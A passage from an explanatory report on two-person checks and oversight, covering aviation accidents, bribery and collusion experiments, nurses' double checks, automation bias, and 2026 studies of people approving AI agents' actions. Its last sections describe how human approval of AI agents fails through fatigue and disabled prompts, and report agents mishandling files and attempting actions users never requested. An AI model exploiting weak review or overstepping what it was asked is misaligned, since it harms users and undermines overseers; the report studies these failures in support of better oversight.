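| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

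The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction to the captain, saying "It says climb". The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" He spoke up again when TCAS called for a faster climb, eight seconds before the collision. The BFU concluded that he probably understood the system and favored obeying it, but wasn't assertive enough to make the captain reconsider. He was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official role on the flight, while the captain was an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls. The captain was also qualified to teach crew resource management, so training alone doesn't guarantee that a captain will listen under pressure.

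The captain had some reason to trust the controller, who spoke urgently and mentioned the other aircraft. But the controller didn't know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. His screen could not show the Boeing's descent until it refreshed 20 seconds before the collision, and he did not hear the Boeing crew's report. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

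The controller had been working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. The Swiss air traffic company had tolerated this arrangement at night for years. Maintenance work had disrupted the telephones and turned off a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. A second controller might have seen the conflict early enough that TCAS would not have been needed.

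The airlines' manuals did not fully settle whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. One of the Tupolev's manuals prohibited maneuvering against TCAS, but another passage called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid for crews who had no contact with a controller. The Boeing operator's guidance was clearer but still left the final decision to the captain. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that American rules already put TCAS first, while ICAO's rules did not address the question. A similar conflict had already nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one of two Japan Airlines jets, carrying 677 people in total, an instruction that contradicted TCAS.

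Under procedures ICAO changed in November 2003, pilots must follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

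The captain still flies the maneuver and can refuse it to avoid, say, a mountain, but no longer weighs the machine's instruction against the controller's. The BFU's reason was that a crew in this position "has no better basis for a decision". TCAS has fresher information than the controller about where both aircraft are, and it only has to choose between climbing and descending. Its instructions to the two aircraft also depend on each other, so a captain who overrules one ruins the plan the other crew is following. Few recommendations from an AI agent have all these features, so the rule is a poor argument for deferring to machines in general. It does show that people can decide in advance, when they have time to think, which machine instructions to obey in an emergency.

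### The 737 MAX and the software missing from the manual

Pilots knew that TCAS existed, even if they disagreed about when to follow its instructions. The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had a harder problem. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the accidents killed 346 people.

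The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb. The pilot could stop it by pressing a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

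Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to let it leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing reasoned that pilots wouldn't need to know about MCAS because a failure would look like any other runaway of the tail's trim motor, and they already had a procedure for that, which was to cut the motor's power with two switches.

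The Lion Air captains therefore had final authority over the aircraft and the physical means to stop MCAS. On the evening before the crash, a different crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft, flipped the switches and landed safely. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit had diagnosed the problem. He may have found it easier to think because he didn't have to fly the aircraft.

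The next morning's crew had no such help. A sensor that read about 21 degrees too high set off several warnings at once, including false ones about speed and altitude. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the copilot. The copilot made smaller corrections, and the aircraft soon dived.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react correctly to such a failure within about four seconds. A 2020 House Transportation Committee report revealed that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. The NTSB criticized Boeing for not testing how pilots would respond to the failure combined with all the other alerts it would set off.

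After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew used it to cut the motor's power, but they had left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made it almost impossible to move the tail with the backup hand wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed about its role but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

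Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. Regulators also required simulator training. These changes strengthened the captain's authority more than rewording the rule could have, because they let pilots understand the software and overpower it. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions similarly needs to know what the agent's tools can do, including any that run without approval.

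### Moral crumple zones

Some people blamed the pilots anyway. At a congressional hearing in May 2019, Representative Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States would have been able to handle the emergency. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators in the crews' position to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to crush in a collision to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

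One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that they could have kept flying. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency. Designers, airlines and regulators shared responsibility for the accident, but much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

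In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the Überlingen collision killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic company of negligent homicide. The convictions came closer to blaming the people who had control, because managers had allowed one person to work alone through the night.

Elish's argument still leaves room for naming someone as responsible. A person who knows they will have to answer for a decision may prepare better, object sooner and refuse to sign what they don't understand. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that it improves people's thinking when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose opinion they can't guess. People who are judged only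 on the outcome, or who learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a decision, tend to become defensive.

Tenerife shows how the wrong kind of accountability can make conduct worse. A new Dutch law set rigid limits on crews' working hours, and a captain who exceeded them risked a fine, prison or the loss of his license. This made him personally answerable for being late, which was easier to measure than whether he was being careful. The limits were so complicated that crews could not work them out in the cockpit. They were meant to keep pilots rested, but the FAA says they had the exact opposite effect at Tenerife, because the approaching deadline preoccupied the captain and probably made him hurry.

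The first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving test car supports both Elish and her critics. In 2018 an Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman crossing the road at night. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking and put one person in the car instead of two, which makes the driver look like a crumple zone. But the driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It was reasonable to hold the driver responsible, but holding nobody else responsible let the company off too lightly.

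### Germanwings and the second person in the cockpit

The captain's final authority also works only if whoever is at the controls wants to land safely. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, probably to use the lavatory. The copilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. The captain tried to break the door down, but airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to prevent forced entry. All 150 people on board died. The captain kept final legal authority throughout the ten-minute descent, but only the copilot could control the aircraft.

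Three days later, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would come in. U.S. airlines already did this, and many European airlines quickly adopted the practice, which resembles the Air Force's rule against leaving anyone alone with a nuclear weapon.

Unlike a member of an Air Force team, however, a flight attendant may not notice a wrong act, such as a pilot selecting a dangerous altitude. The attendant might still open the door for the returning captain, raise the alarm or make a suicidal pilot hesitate. But the attendant may be able to do little against a pilot determined to use force in a small cockpit that contains an axe.

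The practice also created new risks. Crews had to open the cockpit door more often or for longer, at times a hijacker could predict. It also gave cockpit access to a much larger group of employees, whom airlines had generally screened less thoroughly than pilots. In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, saying that it didn't improve safety. There was little evidence on either side, because deliberate crashes by airline pilots are so rare that no airline could measure the effect.

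European regulators put more effort into reaching pilots before they become dangerous. Airlines must now arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them and give pilots access to a support program. Lubitz had hidden his illness from his employer. Investigators thought fear of losing his license and income had discouraged him from reporting it, a problem that a second person in the cockpit could not solve.

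### EASA's study of one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone for much longer. On a long flight, one pilot would sleep for two hours or more during the cruise while the other flew with help from automation. Pilots can already nap in their seats under current European guidance, but only for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully.

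EASA commissioned a study of whether the new arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments, and concluded that equivalent safety could not currently be demonstrated.

One obstacle is noticing when the lone pilot has become ill or fallen asleep. In an older simulation that the study cites, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a human at this. Eye trackers may work poorly with sunglasses or in changing light. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes could discover a collapse too late, and cargo flights may have no attendants. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period,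 and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

The sleeping pilot is also a weak backup. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and the cabin may lose pressure at an altitude where people have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just ended a single-pilot period early. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment didn't test how crews handle a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep.

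The study treats cross-checking as fundamental to two-pilot flying and found no adequate replacement. In one simulated flight, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable steps, such as whether the pilot has entered a valid altitude, but it can't check every judgment like the choice of airport.

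These findings don't show that one pilot is never enough. The experiments were small, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems. EASA limits its own conclusion to current cockpit designs. But regulators have become stricter about some smaller aircraft. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the FAA withdrew an authorization to fly Cessna Citation jets with a single pilot in September 2026, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules.

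Automation will still take on more of the work. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation. EASA plans to introduce "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness, on flights that still have two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves useful on those flights. In the meantime, the second pilot can catch what the new systems miss, and airlines can record how often that happens.

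## Experiments on human checkers working in pairs and with automation

Experimenters can give the same task to people working alone and in pairs and measure the difference, which accident investigators cannot do. They have done this with people tempted to take bribes, nurses preparing medicines and pilots watching automated systems.

### Two officials and a bribe

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the common belief that two officials are harder to bribe than one. At the University of Munich, 192 people played ten rounds of a game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. A client could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could refuse the money, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favor. Returning the favor cost the official 4 units, gave the client 16 and took 24 from the public.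 In most sessions this loss fell on other participants, and in two it reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

A single official decided in half the sessions, and two officials had to agree in the rest. If the two disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange text messages. If that failed, the honest choice won, so either official could veto a dishonest one.

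Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the members of a pair had decided independently, and each had been as willing as a lone official, pairs would have completed only about 6%.

The pairs' decision records help explain this. In about a third of cases, the two officials at first disagreed about returning the favor. The honest one could have prevented a corrupt deal simply by continuing to refuse, but 73% of these disagreements ended in one when each official got the full bribe, and 53% did when they split it.

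Schikora sorted 132 statements from the chats. Some 56% were about earning more, usually by returning the favor so that the client would keep paying, and sometimes by refusing a small bribe to get a larger one. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised that harm, an argument about profit followed in the same chat more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those cases ended corruptly.

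The officials had little reason to refuse a bribe. Both gained from it, nobody could catch or punish them, and they dealt with the same client for ten rounds. A bank employee who checks a colleague's payment normally gets no share of a theft and could go to prison for helping. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens once both approvers stand to gain than about two-person rules in general. It also had only 28 pairs.

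### Why other bribery games give different results

Other researchers have added decision-makers to similar games, with mixed results. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) summarizes two of these experiments. Frank and colleagues (2015) had groups of three play both the briber and the official, and the groups offered and accepted more bribes than individuals did. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added a second person on the briber's side, as when a company requires two managers to approve a payment to an outside agent. The second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

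| Study | Who had to agree | Could they talk? | Effect of requiring agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schikora | Two officials | Yes, if they kept disagreeing | More corrupt deals |
| Frank and colleagues | Three bribers, and three officials | Yes | More bribes offered and accepted |
| Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch | Two bribers | No | None in one round, fewer bribes over several |

In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) had pairs of officials decide on a bribe with or without a 30-second chat beforehand. Individual officials were about as willing either way, accepting 50% of bribes without the chat and 52% with it. But both officials accepted in 25% of cases without the chat and 41% with it.

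Without the chat, the result exactly matches what two people would produce if each accepted half the time and decided independently. With the chat, the correlation between their choices (the r in the joint-miss formula) rose from about zero to about 0.56. The chat also made pairs more likely to refuse together, so it mainly removed disagreement, which had been blocking bribes.

Horten's study is weak evidence by itself because it was a student's seminar paper with 177 participants, who received snacks instead of cash, and the harm to society consisted of tearing up blank sheets of paper. The statistical test also treated repeated choices by the same people as independent. But a stronger study supports the same conclusion. In *Unethical Decisions and Coordination in Groups*, Dato, Feess and colleagues (2025) paid two people only if their reports of a lottery result matched. Nearly all groups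 coordinated their reports when they could talk first. Some agreed to report the truth, depending on how much their members disliked lying, but communication increased dishonesty overall.

Uncertainty about the other person also matters. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the four-eyes principle reduced corruption in their game because it made the outcome harder to predict. The benefit disappeared when they added intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. Outside the laboratory, a corrupt insider who knows which approvers are careless or short of money could remove the benefit in the same way.

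Repetition can encourage or discourage bribery. Schikora's pairs had future bribes to protect and could discuss how to do so. The bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's game couldn't talk, and someone whose partner had vetoed one bribe may have seen little point in proposing another. This explanation fits the results but is unproven, because no experiment has varied repetition, communication and shared gains together.

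Schikora's experiment supports one simple precaution, which is to have approvers record their decisions before they discuss them. The officials in the experiment did this, but the rules then let them revise their choices. If the first refusal had been final, none of the disagreements could have turned into corrupt deals. However, final refusals would also stop approvers from talking each other out of mistaken ones, so the rule suits decisions that are vulnerable to theft better than those where honest people often need to consult.

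### Lying together and betraying each other

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied joint lying with a game in which two people each rolled a die in private. The first reported a number, and the second saw that report before giving their own. They earned money only if the numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Honest pairs would match one time in six, but pairs whose members gained equally reported a match more than 80% of the time.

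The experiment involved 280 people in Germany, with 20 pairs in each version. Pairs reported more matches than people who rolled and reported both numbers alone. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that later researchers repeated the main version and found a similar but smaller effect. Weisel and Shalvi also found less blatant lying when the two players' payments were not aligned. A trader and a settlement clerk whose bonuses come from the same trading profits are therefore a worse pair than two people whose pay doesn't depend on the same result.

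People may also find it easier to do wrong when someone else takes part in the decision. Verbel compared two games with identical payoffs for everyone, one in which an official could accept a citizen's bribe and another in which the official could take the money alone. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to choose the corrupt option when the citizen had offered a bribe, which Verbel attributes to shared responsibility. In a separate experiment, most people judged both acts very inappropriate, so the officials apparently knew they were doing wrong.

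These games leave out the risk, which real thieves face, that an accomplice will cheat them. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) added that risk. Players could stay out and collect 2 units, or enter a die game with a partner. If both reported a six, each earned 6 units. But if the first player reported a six and the second reported a five, the second earned 11 and the first got nothing. An honest player could expect to earn only about 1 unit by entering, so entering was worthwhile only with a partner who would lie to the experimenter but not cheat the other player.

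The researchers recruited 378 students in Rome and divided them into groups of six for 30 rounds. Players ranked the people they wanted to work with. In one version, everyone could see what each member who played in the last round had reported. In the other two, players saw only their current partner's last report, and in one of these a symbol also identified the partner.

| Information available | Chose to enter | Both reported six | Second player betrayed the first |
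|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last report | 94% | 39% | 31% |
| Partner's last report and identity | 82% | 12% | 39% |
| Partner's last report only | 84% | 9% | 37% |

Betrayal was common in every version, but public information helped dishonest players find each other and cooperate. The players with public information happened to have lied more in an earlier solo task, but Andrighetto and colleagues reached the same conclusion after adjusting for this. People who had reported higher numbers in the solo task were also more likely to betray a partner, so people who are willing to collude may also be more likely to betray their accomplices.

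It is less clear whether the risk of betrayal reduced lying overall. When information was limited, second players reported fewer sixes than they had alone. But counting sixes misses other lies, such as falsely reporting a five to take a partner's money.

This mistrust strengthens the case for pairing approvers at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested, because a thief then has to risk approaching a stranger, who might even report the thief to a supervisor. The students never faced that danger.

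### What nurses' double checks catch

Honest people also make mistakes, and for decades hospitals have had a second nurse check certain medicines to try to catch errors. In the hospital study of double checks mentioned earlier (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021), observers at an Australian children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know whether a second nurse had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

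Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses:

- In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check, for example by reading out the calculated dose and asking for confirmation. The researchers called this a "primed" check.
- In 6.5%, the nurses did an incomplete check or none.
- In 1%, or 36 doses, the second nurse checked independently.

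The odds of an error were 11% lower with a required double check, but the data were consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a fifth. This suggests that hospitals get little from the kind of check that nurses usually perform, a quick confirmation of what a colleague has just told them. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to test whether independent checks reduce errors.

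When nurses asked for a second check that the policy didn't require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps nurses give more attention to a check they have chosen to make. Nurses who ask for more checks may also be more careful, and so make fewer errors anyway.

In a 1992 randomized trial in an Australian hospital, Kruse and colleagues found about 3.0 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave medicines and 2.1 when two did. At that rate, preventing one error required double-checking more than 1,000 doses. That could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose but not for a vitamin tablet.

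Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency and assigned 43 pairs of nurses to use either a single or a double check. One error was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which 9% caught with a single check and 33% with a double check. The other was a vial of the wrong drug, which 54% caught with a single check and 100% with a double check. The trial was too small to measure the benefit precisely. The nurses may also have been unusually alert because they knew researchers were watching, yet two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. A wrong label is easier to notice than a wrong calculation, which the second nurse may have to redo from the beginning.

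A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found only 13 studies of double-checking medicines, three of which they considered good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association between double-checking and errors, and the third measured only whether nurses carried out the checks. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Few reported whether the checks were independent, so the evidence was too limited to show whether hospitals should drop the second check or do it properly.

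### Do two people notice when automation is wrong?

A machine can bias two people at once, much as a nurse who reads out a dose can bias a colleague. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied this in the 1990s, when airlines were introducing more automated cockpits. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

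In a 1999 experiment, students did a simplified flying task that included watching several gauges. Some had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed a problem, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the same gauges without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

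Skitka, Mosier and colleagues then asked whether a second person would help. In an experiment published in 2000, students did a similar task either alone or in two-person crews. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid had not reported (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction but have no prompt to look for a problem when the aid reports nothing.

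Professional pilots, like students, made errors when using automation. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced airline pilots received a false engine fire warning that their other instruments did not support, and virtually all of them shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. In a 2001 study, professional two-person crews made automation errors at about the same rates as pilots flying alone.

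These experiments are more than 20 years old, used aids far simpler than current AI systems, and involved short sessions with few failures. But they cast doubt on the idea that a second person watching the same machine will automatically correct the first. If both people wait for the alert, they will both miss the problems it doesn't flag. A crew could do better if one person read the raw gauges while the other followed the aid.

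### Experiments with AI advice

More recent studies have found the same weakness in people who use AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

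Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

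The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop. The researchers used an older AI model, but this matters little because they wrote the errors themselves. The high error rate matters more, because doctors who find mistakes in half their cases have good reason to become suspicious, while doctors using an AI that is wrong once in 500 cases get little practice at catching its errors.

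What people must do to register a disagreement can also affect how often they disagree. Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review labels suggested by an AI system. Some only had to flag a wrong label, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who viewed it favorably. An organization that wants its approvers to refuse bad requests should therefore make refusing at least as easy as approving, and let someone else work out the correction.

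Most of these experiments test one reviewer at a time. Evidence on pairs comes from breast-cancer screening, because many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, half received this standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read each of the rest. The radiologists in this group could also see what the AI had marked.

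Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the group with standard double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on cancers that appeared between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under double reading. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory game, because the radiologists were doing their real jobs and the researchers followed what happened to the patients.

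The trial supports concentrating second reviewers on risky cases instead of spreading them evenly. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the second radiologist and how much from the AI's marks. The AI also wasn't trying to get an image approved, and the radiologists could examine the mammogram for themselves.

### Trained staff and real penalties

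The laboratory findings on dishonesty are the hardest to apply to a workplace. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of joint-lying experiments, with 10,923 participants in total. On average, groups took about 36% of the dishonest gain available to them. They lied more in laboratories than in field studies, and less when the lie hurt a third party. The researchers left out experiments that punished lying, so the 36% can't predict how often employees would steal if they could be fired or prosecuted for it.

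Professional training alone doesn't seem to make pairs more honest. Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, let 186 finance professionals and 222 students take as much money as they liked from 16 strangers. Each person decided once alone and once with a partner, after the two had exchanged text messages. They took 66.8% of the strangers' money when alone and 67.7% in pairs. None of 960 analyses of the data showed a statistically significant effect of deciding in a pair.

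The stakes were higher than in most such games. A professional selected for payment received about €245 on average, though only one in 16 was selected. Taking the money broke no rule and carried no penalty, and neither partner had the job of checking the other. Only 6% of the professionals worked in risk management. The study is good evidence that adding a second person does not by itself make finance workers more generous, but it doesn't test how they would act as accountable approvers.

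Some employees collude despite real penalties. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 51% of internal frauds involved more than one person, and a KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters in which 62% had colluded. If a two-person rule stops most people who try to steal alone, the frauds that remain will mostly involve groups, so these figures don't measure how often such rules fail. They also include only people who were caught.

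The effect of accountability on mistakes depends on what people have to answer for. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students checked the automated aid more carefully and made fewer errors than students who weren't accountable for either. But in the 1998 study of airline pilots, telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Adding a signature line alone can't create that attitude, but a manager could ask approvers to explain what evidence they checked.

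The findings on nurses and radiologists are the most likely to carry over, because they were trained people doing familiar work. The nurses in the Australian hospital could already be disciplined for giving a wrong dose, yet their checks were rarely independent. Penalties can discourage theft because a thief knows he is stealing, but a nurse who confirms a colleague's wrong calculation thinks the dose is right. The threat of punishment therefore helps only if it leads her to do the calculation herself.

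## Trials and usage records of people approving AI agents' actions

Nurses and radiologists usually have some time for each check, but people who supervise AI agents face a much faster stream of requests. In 2026, several researchers and AI companies published measurements of how well these supervisors cope.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

For the trial of permission prompts mentioned earlier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one of the coding agent's prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks each action for the user.

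The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second tester would not have helped much. If two people each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands and err independently, about 75% of those commands get past both of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 81% do. Catching as many dangerous commands as the classifier did alone would take about 15 independent testers, each with a veto.

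Adding a human veto to the classifier raises the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, whereas a 13.6% catch rate would have stopped about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize. Nobody knows in advance which commands the classifier will miss, so a person would have to review everything it allowed to find those six.

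Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

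A developer guarding their own company's database might do better than testers who had nothing at stake. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that people can't safely click through constant prompts, but he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% and asked for more independent confirmation.

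Anthropic found that people missed six out of seven dangerous commands, but it still advises that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice makes sense if people pay more attention when reviewing a few important changes than when clicking through routine commands, and there is some evidence for this in Anthropic's usage records.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. People apparently give more thought to fewer, larger decisions. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs in use and concludes that the most common kind of prompt, a raw one-line command, gives the reviewer the least information.

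Still, a developer may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design, not because they think it is dangerous. An approved plan also leaves many details unspecified. For example, a reviewer who reads "clear out the old test data" can't tell which database the agent will delete it from.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading what they approve. OpenAI's AI reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, cannot get bored, yet it approves around 99% of the actions it examines. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can damage, and 720 needed review. At a 99% approval rate, the reviewer would refuse about seven of those 720. Testers' approval of plainly dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention.

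By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without their approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

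According to The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users may have learned to trust the agent. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as proof of what the user wants.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. Case reports like these can't show how often automatic approval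 causes harm.

Anthropic has tried to compare the two arrangements in real use by having an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

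### Eighteen decisions in plain language

People judge approval requests better when the requests are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of these seven.

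That is more than four times the testers' rate, but the task was easier. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount of money. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. They also made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each. Even so, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only seven let it announce the trip publicly.

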